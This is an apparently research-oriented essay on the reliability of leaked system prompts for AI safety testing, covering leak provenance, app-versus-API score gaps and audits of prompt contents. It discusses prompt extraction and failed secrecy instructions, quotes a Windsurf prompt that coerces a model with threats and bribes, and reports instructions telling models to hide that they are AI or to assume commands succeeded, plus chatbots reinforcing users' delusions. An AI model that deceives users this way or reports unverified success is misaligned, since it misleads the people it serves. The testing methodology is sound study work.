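Testers sometimes want to know what changed between two versions of a prompt, for example to explain why a product has become more cautious. Patsakis and colleagues measured turnover, the number of words added plus the number removed from one version to the next, so replacing one word counts as two. Anthropic's official prompts changed by an average of 1,319 words per step over 12 Sonnet releases and 1,424 over nine Opus releases. A chain of leaked Claude prompts from CL4R1T4S changed by 15,049 words per step, more than ten times as much.

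Much of the difference in turnover comes from length. Leaked files are on average 6.6 times as long as their published counterparts, so they would show several times the turnover even if Anthropic revised every part of the prompt at the same pace. If that ratio holds across the whole chain of versions, length leaves a factor of about 1.6 unexplained.

The largest change in the leaked text came between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, when it lost 9,959 words and gained 16,946. The older file has 14,190 words, so 70 per cent of it disappeared. Of the added words, 10,262 were about tools. Yet Willison, who asked Claude's app for its list of tools just after the release of Opus 4.7, believed that the list hadn't changed since Opus 4.6. Anthropic may have rewritten the tools' descriptions and kept their names. It seems more likely that the two captures came from sessions with different features switched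 on, or that the people who made them kept different parts. Such differences may also explain the smaller changes between other versions. Patsakis and colleagues similarly treat the chains of leaked prompts as evidence that the record of leaks is unstable.

Formatting differences also slightly inflate the apparent change between versions of a prompt. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compares leaked copies of the Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 prompts. The section on lists and bullet points begins with a Markdown heading in one and a tag in angle brackets in the other. Either Anthropic or a contributor may have made this change, but a program that counts words will count it as changed text in both cases.

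Some changes in leaked copies are real. Breunig noticed that Fable 5.1's prompt had lost a passage telling Claude not to foster over-reliance on itself or encourage people to keep talking to it, and Willison's comparison of the official texts shows the same deletion. Breunig also found that a rule about which financial details count as sensitive had grown much longer. That rule probably belongs to the memory instructions, which Anthropic doesn't publish. If so, nobody outside the company can confirm the change.

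The official changes are short, but they can matter a great deal to a safety test. The Fable 5.1 prompt dropped the passage on over-reliance and added a ban on reproducing song lyrics, poems or book passages "in whole or in part", with an exception for lyrics and poems from before 1929. It also gained a paragraph instructing Claude to decline to give specific protocols for dosing illegal drugs. HarmBench includes requests for copyrighted text, and drugs were the subject on which Fable 5.1 lagged behind Opus 5 when Anthropic tested the models without a system prompt. A tester who ran Fable 5.1 with its predecessor's prompt would leave out the new instructions on both subjects.

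### Real text that was never in use

An authentic prompt, written by the vendor's staff, may never have been used in a conversation with a customer. In February 2025 a prompt for Windsurf, Codeium's code editor, began to circulate. It told the model that it was an expert coder who "desperately needs money for your mother's cancer treatment", that its predecessor "was killed" for not checking its work, and that Codeium would pay it a billion dollars for a good job. In *Leaked Windsurf prompt*, Willison reports that he installed the editor and found the text in its files.

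That settled where the words came from, but a Windsurf engineer, Andy Zhang, then replied that the prompt was "purely for r&d" and that neither Cascade, the editor's assistant, nor anything else in production used it. The only evidence for this is an employee's word about an embarrassing text. His claim is still plausible, because companies often ship software with unused material in it, and finding a text in a program's files doesn't show that the program sends it to a model. A tester who used the prompt as an example of a commercial coding assistant's prompt might have measured how a model behaves under threats and bribes that no customer's session contained.

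The opposite failure happened at xAI five months later, when Grok posted antisemitic messages on X. Willison read the published prompts and guessed that the cause was a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI then ran experiments with parts of the instructions removed and blamed other lines, including one that told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". That line doesn't appear anywhere in the history of the published prompts. Willison said xAI was updating its repository by hand and urged the company to automate the updates. The official source was therefore missing the instructions that mattered most for safety while they were causing harm.

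### Which products get into the collections

A prompt enters a collection only if somebody wants it and manages to get it. Contributors are mostly people who enjoy working out how AI products are built, and they start with the products they use. In the corpus of Patsakis and colleagues, 113 files come from OpenAI and 97 from Anthropic, which together make up 52 per cent of the total. The other 60 vendors average just over three files each, and many of these vendors make tools for programmers.

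Prompts that are easy to extract are also more likely to be collected, so companies that make little effort to keep theirs secret will be well represented. In Willison's judgement, OpenAI mostly doesn't seem to try. Vercel, whose product v0 builds web applications on request, at first put complicated processing around its prompt to protect it but later gave up. After a leak, its chief technology officer, Malte Ubl, explained that a prompt is of little use without the models, tests and user interface around it, Willison reports in *Leaked system prompts from Vercel v0*.

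The collections can't show how often an instruction to keep a prompt secret fails, because they contain only the failures. Among the 62 vendors in the corpus, 35 have prompts with at least one defence against manipulation, most often just an instruction not to disclose the prompt, and those prompts leaked anyway. Patsakis and colleagues sensibly warn against regarding such instructions as an effective barrier, but the corpus would look the same if a thousand other products had used them and kept their prompts private.

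Some deployments' prompts have almost no chance of appearing in these collections. A model that sorts invoices or fills in database fields for another program has no chat window where someone could ask for its prompt. A bank's assistant may answer only customers who have logged in. The bike shop's bot might reveal its two-sentence prompt to the first person who asked, but nobody has a reason to ask. Downloading more files from the same collections won't correct this, because those files were selected in the same way.

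It isn't clear whether the filter raises or lowers a safety score. A product whose instructions are easy to extract may have a prompt with few defences, and a model under such a prompt might also comply more easily with harmful requests. But the product's maker may instead have protected what matters and decided, as Vercel did, that the prompt didn't need protecting.

### A check for a single file

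Before using a file in a test, a tester can go through the following checks, most of which take minutes.

1. Find the origin. The file should name the product, the model, the date of capture and the person who made it, and ideally link to the conversation or program it came from. If it gives only a product name, it could belong to any version of that product.
2. Look for the vendor's own text. For Claude's apps this is Anthropic's archive, and for an open-source tool it is the source code. Compute containment against the version in force on the capture date. If the figure is low, read the unmatched passages to see whether they are missing, reworded or merely reformatted.
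3. Look for a second capture, preferably by another person using another method. Then check that it isn't a copy of the first.
4. Read the file for signs of summary or editing. An introduction addressed to the reader, or instructions about the model in place of instructions to it, suggest a summary. The second sign fails for Claude, whose real prompts refer to it by name in the third person.
5. Ask whether the text was in live use. A capture from a running product is better evidence of this than text found in a program's files. Search for any statement by the vendor, as in the Windsurf case.
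6. Note which features were on. Two accurate captures of one product can differ by thousands of words if only one session had web search or memory.

The Grok 3 file of 23 April 2025 passes the first check, since it has a date and a link to a shared conversation, and fails the fourth. It shouldn't go into a test as a verbatim prompt. The file of 4 May does better, and a tester could record it like this:

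This leaked system prompt for the Grok 3 chat product was captured from a shared conversation on 4 May 2025. It nearly matches a separate capture from 27 April, but has not yet been compared with the Grok 3 prompt that xAI published later in May. It is unknown which features were enabled in the session. The captured text is probably close to verbatim.

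## Testing whether a copied prompt reproduces the product

Wang and colleagues pasted copies of five chat products' system prompts into API requests, and on average this brought the API's scores no closer to the products' own. Even a tester with an accurate copy of a flagship prompt may therefore not be testing the flagship product, because the system prompt is only one of several things that differ between a vendor's app and its API.

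### What else separates the app from the API

Wang and colleagues divide the path from question to answer into nine layers, any of which could change a test result. These matter most for safety testing:

- Routing: the app may choose which model answers, depending on the user's subscription, an unannounced experiment or the message itself. OpenAI has announced that ChatGPT may pass sensitive conversations to another model, including one that reasons before it answers. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found no indication that this happens over the API.
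- Model version: the app and the API may run different versions of a model under the same name, and outsiders can't check.
- Sampling and reasoning settings: these control how much randomness goes into the choice of words and how long the model reasons first. The vendor fixes them in the app, while an API user can change many of them.
- Memory: the app may add custom instructions or details from earlier conversations.
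- Tools: the app may search the web unasked, whereas an API request has only the tools that the deployer supplies.
- Filters: other software may block or alter a message before the model receives it, or an answer before the user does.
- Input handling: one app turned long pasted questions into file attachments, so Wang and colleagues had to enter the text another way.

A tester can imitate the tools and some of the settings over the API, but not the vendor's router or filters.

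A single setting, such as web search, can reverse the result of comparing a product with its API. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, put the same questions to ChatGPT's website and to the API version of the same model, GPT-5.3 Instant. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safety, ChatGPT was 2.6 percentage points less accurate than the API with web search off and 3.8 points more accurate with it on.

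### The gap without a system prompt

Wang and colleagues tested seven systems (two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini) on nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They sent each question to the app and to the closest matching API model within seconds of each other, and did this five times between March and May 2026. They opened new browser profiles, switched off memory, and disabled tools in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini's web search can't be turned off, so they began each Gemini question with a request not to search. The API requests had no system prompt.

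Accuracy was on average 3.4 points higher over the API than in the product, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.2 to 5.6. All seven systems scored higher over the API, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. But the gap varied a lot between benchmarks, and sometimes accuracy was higher in the product. On BBQ, the test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant over the API (92.8 to 91.5 per cent) but lower in ChatGPT (90.8 to 93.9).

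None of the nine benchmarks measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, so the 3.4-point gap doesn't measure a difference in unsafe-response rates. AITA is the closest to a safety test. It uses disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each dispute appears twice, once with the narrator in the right and once rewritten to put the narrator in the wrong. A model fails a pair if it sides with the narrator both times, and its score is the share of pairs it passes, so a flattering model scores low. AITA also had the largest average gap, almost 12 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.6 per cent over the API and 44.2 per cent in the app.

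Wang and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether each question in the app started a new conversation. It probably made little difference, because when they reran the bias test for two systems with a new conversation for each question, the scores changed by less than a point.

### The gap with a copied prompt

Wang and colleagues repeated the API runs for five of the systems with a publicly circulated copy of each product's system prompt. They say they left out the other systems because those had no public prompt, but Anthropic does publish the prompt for one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5.

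The table gives the app's score minus the API's, in percentage points, first with no system prompt on the API and then with the copied one. A perfect copy would bring the second number to about zero. The last row averages the absolute differences.

| Benchmark | GPT 5.3 Instant | GPT 5.4 Thinking | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science exams) | −1.2 → 0.8 | −0.8 → 0.5 | 0.0 → 2.1 | −0.8 → 0.5 | 0.0 → 0.1 |
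| GSM8K (school maths) | −5.0 → −5.3 | −2.7 → −2.0 | −0.1 → −1.2 | −0.9 → −0.4 | −1.6 → −1.2 |
| HellaSwag (completing a scene) | 3.1 → 28.3 | −0.6 → 3.9 | −1.5 → 0.4 | −3.3 → −0.4 | −0.5 → 1.7 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | −2.8 → 1.0 | −4.0 → −3.2 | −0.4 → 0.6 | −2.1 → −1.8 | 0.4 → 3.0 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −8.7 → −8.1 | −4.5 → −4.2 | 0.0 → 2.0 | −0.5 → 4.2 | −1.8 → 1.3 |
| WinoGrande (filling a blank) | −7.4 → −2.6 | −19.0 → −17.6 | −1.1 → −0.1 | −4.1 → −3.0 | −5.0 → −0.2 |
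| BBQ (social bias) | 2.5 → 1.6 | −2.0 → −0.4 | −3.4 → 0.9 | −1.5 → −2.2 | −3.0 → −2.0 |
| AA-Omniscience (expert facts) | −1.7 → 2.5 | −2.6 → 1.5 | −5.7 → −8.6 | −3.5 → −8.3 | −9.8 → −2.2 |
| AITA (flattery) | 3.0 → 14.1 | −9.2 → 2.2 | −11.0 → −19.8 | −10.8 → −9.7 | −19.0 → 10.9 |
| Average size | 3.9 → 7.1 | 5.0 → 3.9 | 2.6 → 4.0 | 3.1 → 3.4 | 4.6 → 2.5 |

The copied prompt narrowed the gap in 28 of the 45 cells and widened it in 17. The average gap went from 3.8 to 4.2 points. Wang and colleagues report higher averages, 6.5 and 6.4, which don't match a plain average of their own cells, but they also find no significant change. With the copied prompt, 22 of the 45 gaps were still statistically significant.

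One cell, GPT 5.3 Instant on HellaSwag, accounts for the rise in the average from 3.8 to 4.2. The model scored 88.3 per cent with no system prompt and 91.3 per cent in ChatGPT, but only 63.0 per cent with the copied prompt. Without that cell, the average would have fallen from 3.9 to 3.6. Still, a tester who had used only the copied prompt would have reported a serious weakness that ChatGPT doesn't have.

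The AITA row is the most worrying for safety testers. With the copied prompt, GPT 5.4 Thinking's score fell from 84.8 to 73.4 per cent, close to the app's 75.6. Gemini's score fell from 85.8 to 55.9, well below the app's 66.8. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 79.2 to 88.0, further from the app's 68.1. So we can't assume that a copied prompt will give a score between those of the bare API and the product, or even that the score will be consistently too high or too low.

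The copied prompts did reproduce how much the answers varied. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 97.2 per cent of the time over the API without a system prompt, 95.4 per cent with one, and 94.8 per cent in the apps. The difference between the last two wasn't significant. But an API setup can vary as much as the product and still get different questions wrong.

Sampling and reasoning settings are unlikely to explain the remaining gaps on BBQ and HellaSwag. Wang and colleagues varied these settings for four models on both benchmarks. Changing the sampling settings never moved accuracy by more than 1.6 points, and none of the changes was significant. Changing the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in one of eight comparisons, where accuracy varied by 2.2 points. The settings may matter more on AITA, where the gaps are much larger.

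Wang and colleagues warn that the circulated prompts may be incomplete or out of date, so the experiment doesn't show that an exact, current prompt would fail. The copies may also describe the products with their tools on, while the apps in this comparison had them switched off where possible. If a tester pastes such a prompt into a request without tools, the model gets instructions for searches and file operations that it can't carry out. The experiment still fairly tests what most outside testers would do, since they have to rely on the same circulated files.

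### Conversations about delusions

Larger differences between app and API have appeared in long conversations with simulated vulnerable users. Kirgis and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, half in the app and half over the API. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who was drawn to conspiracy theories, showed signs of mania or was exploring odd ideas. Two research assistants marked each reply for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four protective ones, such as suggesting outside help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3, and one reply could contain several instances.

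ChatGPT-4o's harmful behaviour averaged 12.7 points per reply over the API and 7.4 in the app, while its protective behaviour averaged 0.3 points over the API and 2.4 in the app. By the same measure, it referred users to help about forty times as much in the app. ChatGPT-5 did slightly worse in the app, averaging 2.3 points of harmful behaviour against 2.0 over the API, and 3.2 points of protective behaviour against 5.1. With only 14 conversations in each condition, the ChatGPT-5 differences could be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the difference in ChatGPT-4o's harmful behaviour.

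A tester who used only the API would have overstated the improvement from one model to the next, because harmful behaviour fell by 85 per cent over the API but by only 69 per cent in the app. At the start of a conversation, ChatGPT-4o reinforced delusions more over the API than in the app, but after about 15 turns the difference had disappeared. A short test would therefore have made the app look safer than it was for people who kept talking.

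### A user who has been hurt

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a single message of about 120 words in *Not the Same Protector*. The speaker, upset and swearing, describes a quarrel over a borrowed perfume that ended in a fall and a bump on the head. They presented the message 30 times to each of four models in three ways: over a voice API with no system prompt, in the app by voice, and in the app as text. They counted the responses that asked about the user's present safety or condition, such as whether anyone was with them.

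| Model | Voice API | App, by voice | App, as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Gemini | 0 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| GPT | 0 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Grok | 0 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

No model asked safety questions over the API, though all four asked them at least sometimes in one version of the app. But every API response told the user to get medical care, as did every response to text in the app. By voice in the app, the number fell to 25 for Claude and Gemini, 21 for GPT and 10 for Grok. A tester would therefore have ranked the API above the voice apps on medical advice but below them on safety questions.

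### Why these studies don't isolate the system prompt

The apps' hidden system prompts may not explain these differences, because too much else changed at the same time. Lee and colleagues used different models over the API and in the app for three of the four vendors. Gemini, for example, was 3.1 Flash-Lite over the API and 3.5 Flash in the app. GPT's app responses came from a mode designed for tasks, and eight of its API responses hit a length limit, which could have cut off a question at the end.

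The comparison is closest for Claude, because Lee and colleagues name the same model, Sonnet 5, in all three conditions. Anthropic's API didn't accept audio, so Claude received a transcript through the API and the text itself in the app. It asked about safety in none of the API responses and in 23 of the app responses. But the transcript came with measurements of the speaker's pitch, pauses and loudness, which may have made the message look like a recording to analyse.

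Kirgis and colleagues came closer to holding the model constant. OpenAI says the API versions they used point to the models in ChatGPT, but routing, filters and the system prompt could still have differed. Kirgis and colleagues also reached the API through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many vendors. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) stopped using OpenRouter after its results differed from those of the vendors' own APIs by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale.

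To learn how much of the gap comes from the system prompt, either team would also have had to test the same API model with the app's exact prompt, which outsiders rarely have. Controlled experiments can change a prompt's wording and hold everything else fixed, but they measure how the prompt affects a model, not whether the result matches a product.

### Checking a copy against the product

A tester can still use a copied prompt as a stand-in for a product after comparing the two on a sample.

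1. Write down the claim and the largest gap it can bear before collecting any data. Suppose the claim is that a product's unsafe-response rate is below 10 per cent, and the copy's rate is 5 per cent. The claim survives as long as the product is less than 5 points worse than the copy. A claim that one product is safer than another needs a much smaller gap, because the errors in the two copies may run in opposite directions.
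2. Draw a few hundred requests from the full test, with some from every category of harm and some that are safe to answer. Encarnación and colleagues calculated a minimum of 197 questions for detecting a small difference, roughly that between 5 and 10 per cent. That minimum fits the comparison of one measured rate with a fixed value. Comparing two independently measured rates takes about twice as many.
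3. Send each request to the app, to the API with the copied prompt and to the API with no system prompt. The last condition shows whether the copied prompt helps at all. Match the model name, tools and settings as closely as possible, start a new conversation each time, and run all three conditions on the same days.
4. Repeat every request at least three times, because some disagreement is ordinary variation. On SafetyBench without web search, Encarnación and colleagues found that ChatGPT and the API chose different answers 10.3 per cent of the time. But two runs in ChatGPT already differed 8.2 per cent of the time, and two runs over the API 4.3 per cent.
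5. Calculate the gap with a margin of error, separately for each category of harm where the numbers allow. An overall gap near zero can hide a product that is stricter than the copy about drugs and laxer about self-harm.

For a single run of n requests, let b be the number on which only the copy gave an unsafe response and c the number on which only the product did. Then

gap = (b − c) / n

standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

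and the 95 per cent interval is roughly the gap plus or minus two standard errors. With repeated runs, the tester should average the results for each request first, since three answers to one question are not three independent questions.

In an invented comparison with 300 harmful requests, the copy gives 15 unsafe responses and the product gives 6, with 4 requests common to both lists. That leaves 11 requests where only the copy is unsafe (b) and 2 where only the product is (c). The gap is 3 percentage points, with an interval from about 0.6 to 5.4, so the copy is probably less safe than the product. Testing the copy would still support the correct claim that the product's rate is below 10 per cent. But if a rival product has a rate of 4 per cent, the copy's rate of 5 per cent would make the original product look less safe than the rival, when its own rate is only 2 per cent.

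If the interval extends past the tolerable gap, the tester can collect more data or run the whole test in the app. For the most serious harms, where a single failure matters, hardly any gap is tolerable, so the app is the only sensible place to test. A tester who does neither can honestly report the result only as that of a named model given a particular prompt, and should leave the product's name out of the headline.

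Testing in the app is slow. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours. At that rate, sending 300 requests three times each would occupy one account for most of a day. They also warn that vendors' terms may restrict automated use of the apps. Research assistants working with Kirgis and colleagues copied and pasted each turn by hand, which is practical for dozens of conversations but not for thousands.

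The comparison also goes out of date. Scarso and colleagues asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast gave it about 75 over the API and 72 on the web, so the API would have seemed an adequate substitute for the product. By February 2026 the API still gave 75, but 13 of 15 answers on the web were 0. The API can change too. Kirgis and colleagues compared their results with an earlier run of the same scenarios and found that ChatGPT-5's API version showed far more harmful than protective behaviour in August 2025 and the reverse in October. A tester should therefore date the comparison and repeat it whenever the vendor changes the model or the prompt. The tester should also repeat it at regular intervals, because vendors don't announce every change.

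## Comparing flagship prompts with those of smaller deployers

Even a perfect copy of a flagship prompt describes only one product. Whether a result from it applies to the bike shop depends partly on how similar the two prompts are. Researchers have measured the prompts of well-known products and those of ordinary developers in separate studies with different definitions, so comparing them takes some arithmetic. The prompts of well-known products are clearly much longer. How well they protect users varies widely between vendors, and the studies of smaller deployers didn't count safety instructions.

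### What fills a flagship prompt

The best figures on length come from 407 leaked and published files that Patsakis and colleagues collected and sorted by hand into six types of product. The last column gives the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the lengths vary.

| Type of product | Files | Mean words | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | 155 | 5,630 | 7,114 |
| Coding agent | 108 | 3,878 | 4,975 |
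| Narrow or embedded assistant | 99 | 1,368 | 2,218 |
| Autonomous agent | 22 | 4,590 | 6,906 |
| App builder | 18 | 7,153 | 12,219 |
| Search or research assistant | 5 | 989 | 345 |

The mean length of all 407 files is about 4,080 words. Patsakis and colleagues call chat prompts the longest group, but by their own figures, prompts for app builders, which write a whole application on request, have a higher mean.

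A typical file is probably much shorter than these means suggest. In every group except the search assistants, the standard deviation is larger than the mean. Because word counts can't be negative, this means that a few very long files, such as the 34,900-word file for Claude Cowork, pull the mean up. Patsakis and colleagues publish no medians, so 5,630 words is not a reliable estimate of the length of an ordinary chat prompt.

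Many of the 99 narrow assistant files are only pieces of flagship products, such as the extra instructions for a chatbot's voice mode or separate blocks of rules about images. The 99 files are therefore not a ready-made sample of small deployments.

Tools take up most of the text. The keyword program that Patsakis and colleagues used assigned 58.0 per cent of the classified words to tools, 12.4 per cent to formatting and style, 7.4 per cent to memory and context, and 5.4 per cent to safety policy. Identity, legal rules and defences against hidden instructions together account for about 5 per cent, and the rest is unsorted. The share for tools exceeds 80 per cent in the prompts of coding and autonomous agents.

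These percentages are rough because the program was only 73 per cent accurate. The true share of safety text could be several points higher or lower, though tools would almost certainly still come first. The percentages also pool all the words in the corpus, so the Cowork file counts as much as 25 average-length prompts for narrow assistants.

At 5.4 per cent, safety policy still takes up about 220 words of the average file, ten times the length of the bike shop's entire prompt, but it is unevenly spread. Patsakis and colleagues also labelled each file by its general stance. Of the 155 chat files, 152 stressed either caution or truth-seeking, while every coding agent, autonomous agent, app builder and search assistant was labelled purely operational. A tester who fills a sample with coding-tool prompts will mostly be testing instructions about files and terminals.

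The strictest wording follows the same pattern. Of 4,725 lines with words such as NEVER or IMPORTANT, 639 were about tool use and 56 were about harmful content. This ratio of about eleven to one is only a rough guide, because at least 2,291 of the lines fit none of the nine categories that Patsakis and colleagues list.

### Protective and problematic instructions

Word counts are a poor measure of protection, since a single sentence can settle how a model treats a whole class of requests. Lin and colleagues instead judged individual instructions in the prompts of 88 commercial products: 37 chatbots, 25 coding assistants and 26 other tools. They looked for eight things that matter to users:

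- openness about being an AI
- truthfulness
- privacy
- safe use of tools
- respect for the user's choices
- handling of unsafe requests
- prevention of harm
- fairness

An instruction counts as protective if it promotes one of these and as problematic if it undermines one. The audit leaves out instructions that only define what the product does. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed passages and labels, six trained annotators screened them, and three experts made the final decisions. A passage counted as problematic only if all three experts agreed, so the number of problematic instructions is a conservative estimate.

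The audit's abstract mentions 3,249 instructions, but its results are based on 2,346 protective and 74 problematic entries. A passage that bears on two of the eight concerns counts as two entries. The products average 27 protective entries and slightly less than one problematic entry each. All but one of the products have at least one protective instruction, but only 21 address all eight concerns, and 14 of those are general-purpose chatbots.

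The most important gap for safety testers is that only about 60 per cent of the products have any instruction on handling unsafe requests. In the other 40 per cent, the model relies on its training and whatever the prompt says about related subjects, much as it does under the bike shop's prompt.

The prompts of well-known products don't always protect users. In 34 of the 88 products (38.6 per cent), Lin and colleagues found at least one instruction that works against the user's interests. One prompt forbids the model to say that it is an AI. Another tells it to refuse to discuss emotional topics and to offer no support if the user persists, which could seriously harm a person in distress. A third tells the model, when it doesn't see the expected output of a command, to "assume the terminal executed the command successfully and proceed". The most common problem, found in 18.2 per cent of products,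 was a lack of respect for the user's choices, often because a coding assistant or agent was told to act without asking first.

Vendors differ widely. Anthropic's products average 62.3 protective entries and 0.1 problematic ones. Amazon's average 42.0 protective entries, and Cline, an open-source coding assistant, averages 39.5. Venice averages 2.0 protective entries and 3.0 problematic ones. GitHub and Cursor, which make two of the best-known coding assistants, have moderate numbers of protective entries but rank among the vendors with the most problematic ones. A vendor's prompts can also change a lot over time. Grok-2's prompt had six problematic entries, Grok-4's had none, and Grok-4.2's had two.

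Prompt length explains some of the difference in protective entries. The Claude Opus 4.6 prompt has 81 in about 102,000 characters, or 0.8 per thousand. From 2024 to 2025, the average prompt in the audit grew from about 9,000 characters to over 30,000, while its protective entries rose from 15.0 to 38.4. The number per thousand characters therefore fell from about 1.7 to 1.3.

Lin and colleagues also calculated a balance for each product. With P protective and N problematic entries,

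balance = (P − N) / (P + N) × 100%

The products with the lowest balance, down to −20 per cent, all have prompts under 4 kilobytes, or roughly 700 words. Lin and colleagues conclude that short prompts are especially vulnerable because they have too few protective instructions to offset even a few bad ones. The low scores of short prompts are partly a result of the formula. One problematic instruction alongside four protective ones gives a balance of 60 per cent, and alongside sixty it gives 97 per cent, though the bad instruction may do the same damage in both prompts. If auditors find nothing to count in the bike shop's prompt, its balance is undefined, because the formula would divide zero by zero. The audit covered only the text of the prompts, so it can't show how a model behaves under short or long ones.

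### Prompts in public code

For smaller deployers, the largest collection is *Prompts in the Wild* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2026), which gathered 57,640 different prompts from public software projects on GitHub. The paper studies prompts that programmers write into software so that it can repeat the same task with new inputs. The search covered Python files that use either a standard function for sending chat messages to a model or a prompt template from LangChain, a popular toolkit for building on language models.

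Extracting prompts from code takes some work because programmers often store parts of a prompt in different places. One file may contain only a variable's name, while the wording is in another file. Basmov and colleagues wrote a program that finds the text each variable refers to and inserts it. If a value exists only when the software runs, such as a customer's question, the program leaves a placeholder. The researchers then removed empty prompts, prompts made up only of placeholders, and English prompts without a verb.

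Removing repeated prompts also reduced the collection, from 85,209 to 57,640. That makes sense for a study of how varied prompts are, but a tester who wants each deployment to count equally needs the copies, because two businesses with the same prompt are still two deployments. The most frequent prompt appeared 580 times but counts only once after duplicates are removed. Its 43 words of instructions are to give a detailed answer based on the supplied text and to admit when the answer isn't there.

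A language model then divided each prompt into blocks, each with a single function, such as assigning a role or specifying the format of the answer. The average prompt has 6.85 blocks. About a sixth of all blocks are only placeholders for input.

Basmov and colleagues count an average of 2.28 constraints per prompt. Of the prompts, 27.4 per cent have none, nearly 14 per cent have five or more, and one has 155. By this measure the bike shop's prompt is somewhat simpler than average. It has about three blocks: the role, the task and the request for a friendly tone. The last would count as a constraint, because the definition includes requirements of style and format.

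A constraint is therefore not necessarily a safety instruction. The prompt with 580 copies has rules about completeness and admitting ignorance, but none about harmful questions or supplied text, so the model has to decide for itself how to handle them. About 31 per cent of the prompts have at least one negative instruction, but the examples that Basmov and colleagues give mostly forbid such things as long answers or extra text around the output. Safety is not among their 42 kinds of instruction, so the share of these prompts that mention harmful requests is unknown. It could be far below the 60 per cent that Lin and colleagues found in commercial products, but that is a guess.

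Basmov and colleagues show prompt lengths only in a graph, without an average, but the number of blocks allows a rough comparison. The average prompt has 6.85 blocks, so it would need about 600 words per block to reach the flagship corpus's mean of 4,080 words. The blocks quoted in the study are mostly single sentences. At 25 words per block, the average prompt would have about 170 words, fewer than the average flagship file devotes to safety alone. The model that divided the prompts sometimes left several instructions in one block, but a manual check of 728 blocks found this error in only 16. Even if the typical flagship prompt is several times shorter than the mean, the difference in length is hard to doubt.

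The difference would be larger still for system prompts alone, because Basmov and colleagues count all the fixed text in a request, including the part that goes into the user's message. Of the requests that use the chat function, 64 per cent have two messages, nearly always a system message followed by a user message. Another 27 per cent have only one message, which is a user message in 70 per cent of cases. So in about 19 per cent of these requests, the developer supplied no system prompt and put the instructions in the user message. The LangChain templates, over a third of the collection, don't record the role of the text.

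Simple prompts can still have serious uses. The collection has 2,485 prompts about healthcare and 1,052 about law, compared with 898 about customer support.

### Assistants made without programming

Many people who write system prompts don't write software. Anyone with a paid ChatGPT subscription can make a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT with its own instructions, and offer it in OpenAI's GPT Store. HuggingChat, a free chat site run by Hugging Face, has had a similar feature. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used prompts from both to build RealGuardrails, a set of tests and training examples for measuring and improving how well models follow their system prompts.

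These prompts are much closer to those of smaller deployers than Claude's or ChatGPT's own, but Mu and colleagues selected them heavily. They took their GPT Store prompts from two public collections of extracted prompts, and kept 651 that would work outside ChatGPT, without uploaded files or connections to outside services. The GPT Store had more than 3 million custom GPTs in January 2024, so this is about one in 4,600, and somebody had found each of them interesting enough to extract. The same two collections supplied 35 of the 88 prompts in the audit by Lin and colleagues.

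After adding the HuggingChat prompts, Mu and colleagues removed those that were extremely long, partly duplicated, obscene or not in English. They then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to list the guardrails in each remaining prompt, meaning the instructions for which compliance can be judged pass or fail. This definition includes an order to answer only in English but excludes an order to be funny. They discarded prompts in which Claude found no guardrails, such as simple role-playing prompts, which left 1,850 for training and 14 for testing. At most about a third came from the GPT Store.

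This filter removes many of the tersest prompts. It would probably have removed the bike shop's too, because that prompt doesn't forbid anything and whether a tone is friendly is a matter of taste. The filter made sense for Mu and colleagues, since they couldn't test whether a model obeys a rule if the prompt doesn't have one. But the average of 5.1 guardrails per prompt describes only the prompts that passed. Mu and colleagues don't say how many they discarded, but if a quarter of the original prompts had had no guardrails, the average for all of them would have been about 3.8.

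They also edited the 14 test prompts for clarity and added rules to each one requiring the model to stay on task. Real small deployments often lack both clear wording and such rules. A rule like that would give the bike shop's bot a reason to turn away anyone who asked about something other than orders, repairs and returns, including most people with a harmful request. About half of the 239 handwritten tests also add a list of banned words to the prompt. The results therefore show how models handle edited and extended versions of real prompts.

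A prompt can have many guardrails without being a safety policy. For example, one of the GPTs plays Carlos, a duck in Baltimore's harbour who may communicate only in quacks and movements and must keep his past secret. Claude found seven guardrails in this prompt, none of which mentions harmful requests.

### How developers revise their prompts

A collection of finished prompts doesn't show how they were written, so testing whether smaller deployers write quickly and without much checking takes other evidence, such as version histories. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,262 changes to prompts in 243 public projects, using programmers' records of each revision and the short message attached to it.

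The evidence on testing is the strongest sign of improvisation. Tafreshipour and colleagues wanted to run prompts before and after a change to see whether it had the intended effect. Of the 101 projects they examined for this, only seven had suitable tests or example inputs. Some of the others may have had tests that the researchers couldn't use because the prompts needed a database or live data. Developers can also test a prompt by hand without leaving a record. Still, most of these projects apparently had no repeatable way to check what a new instruction did.

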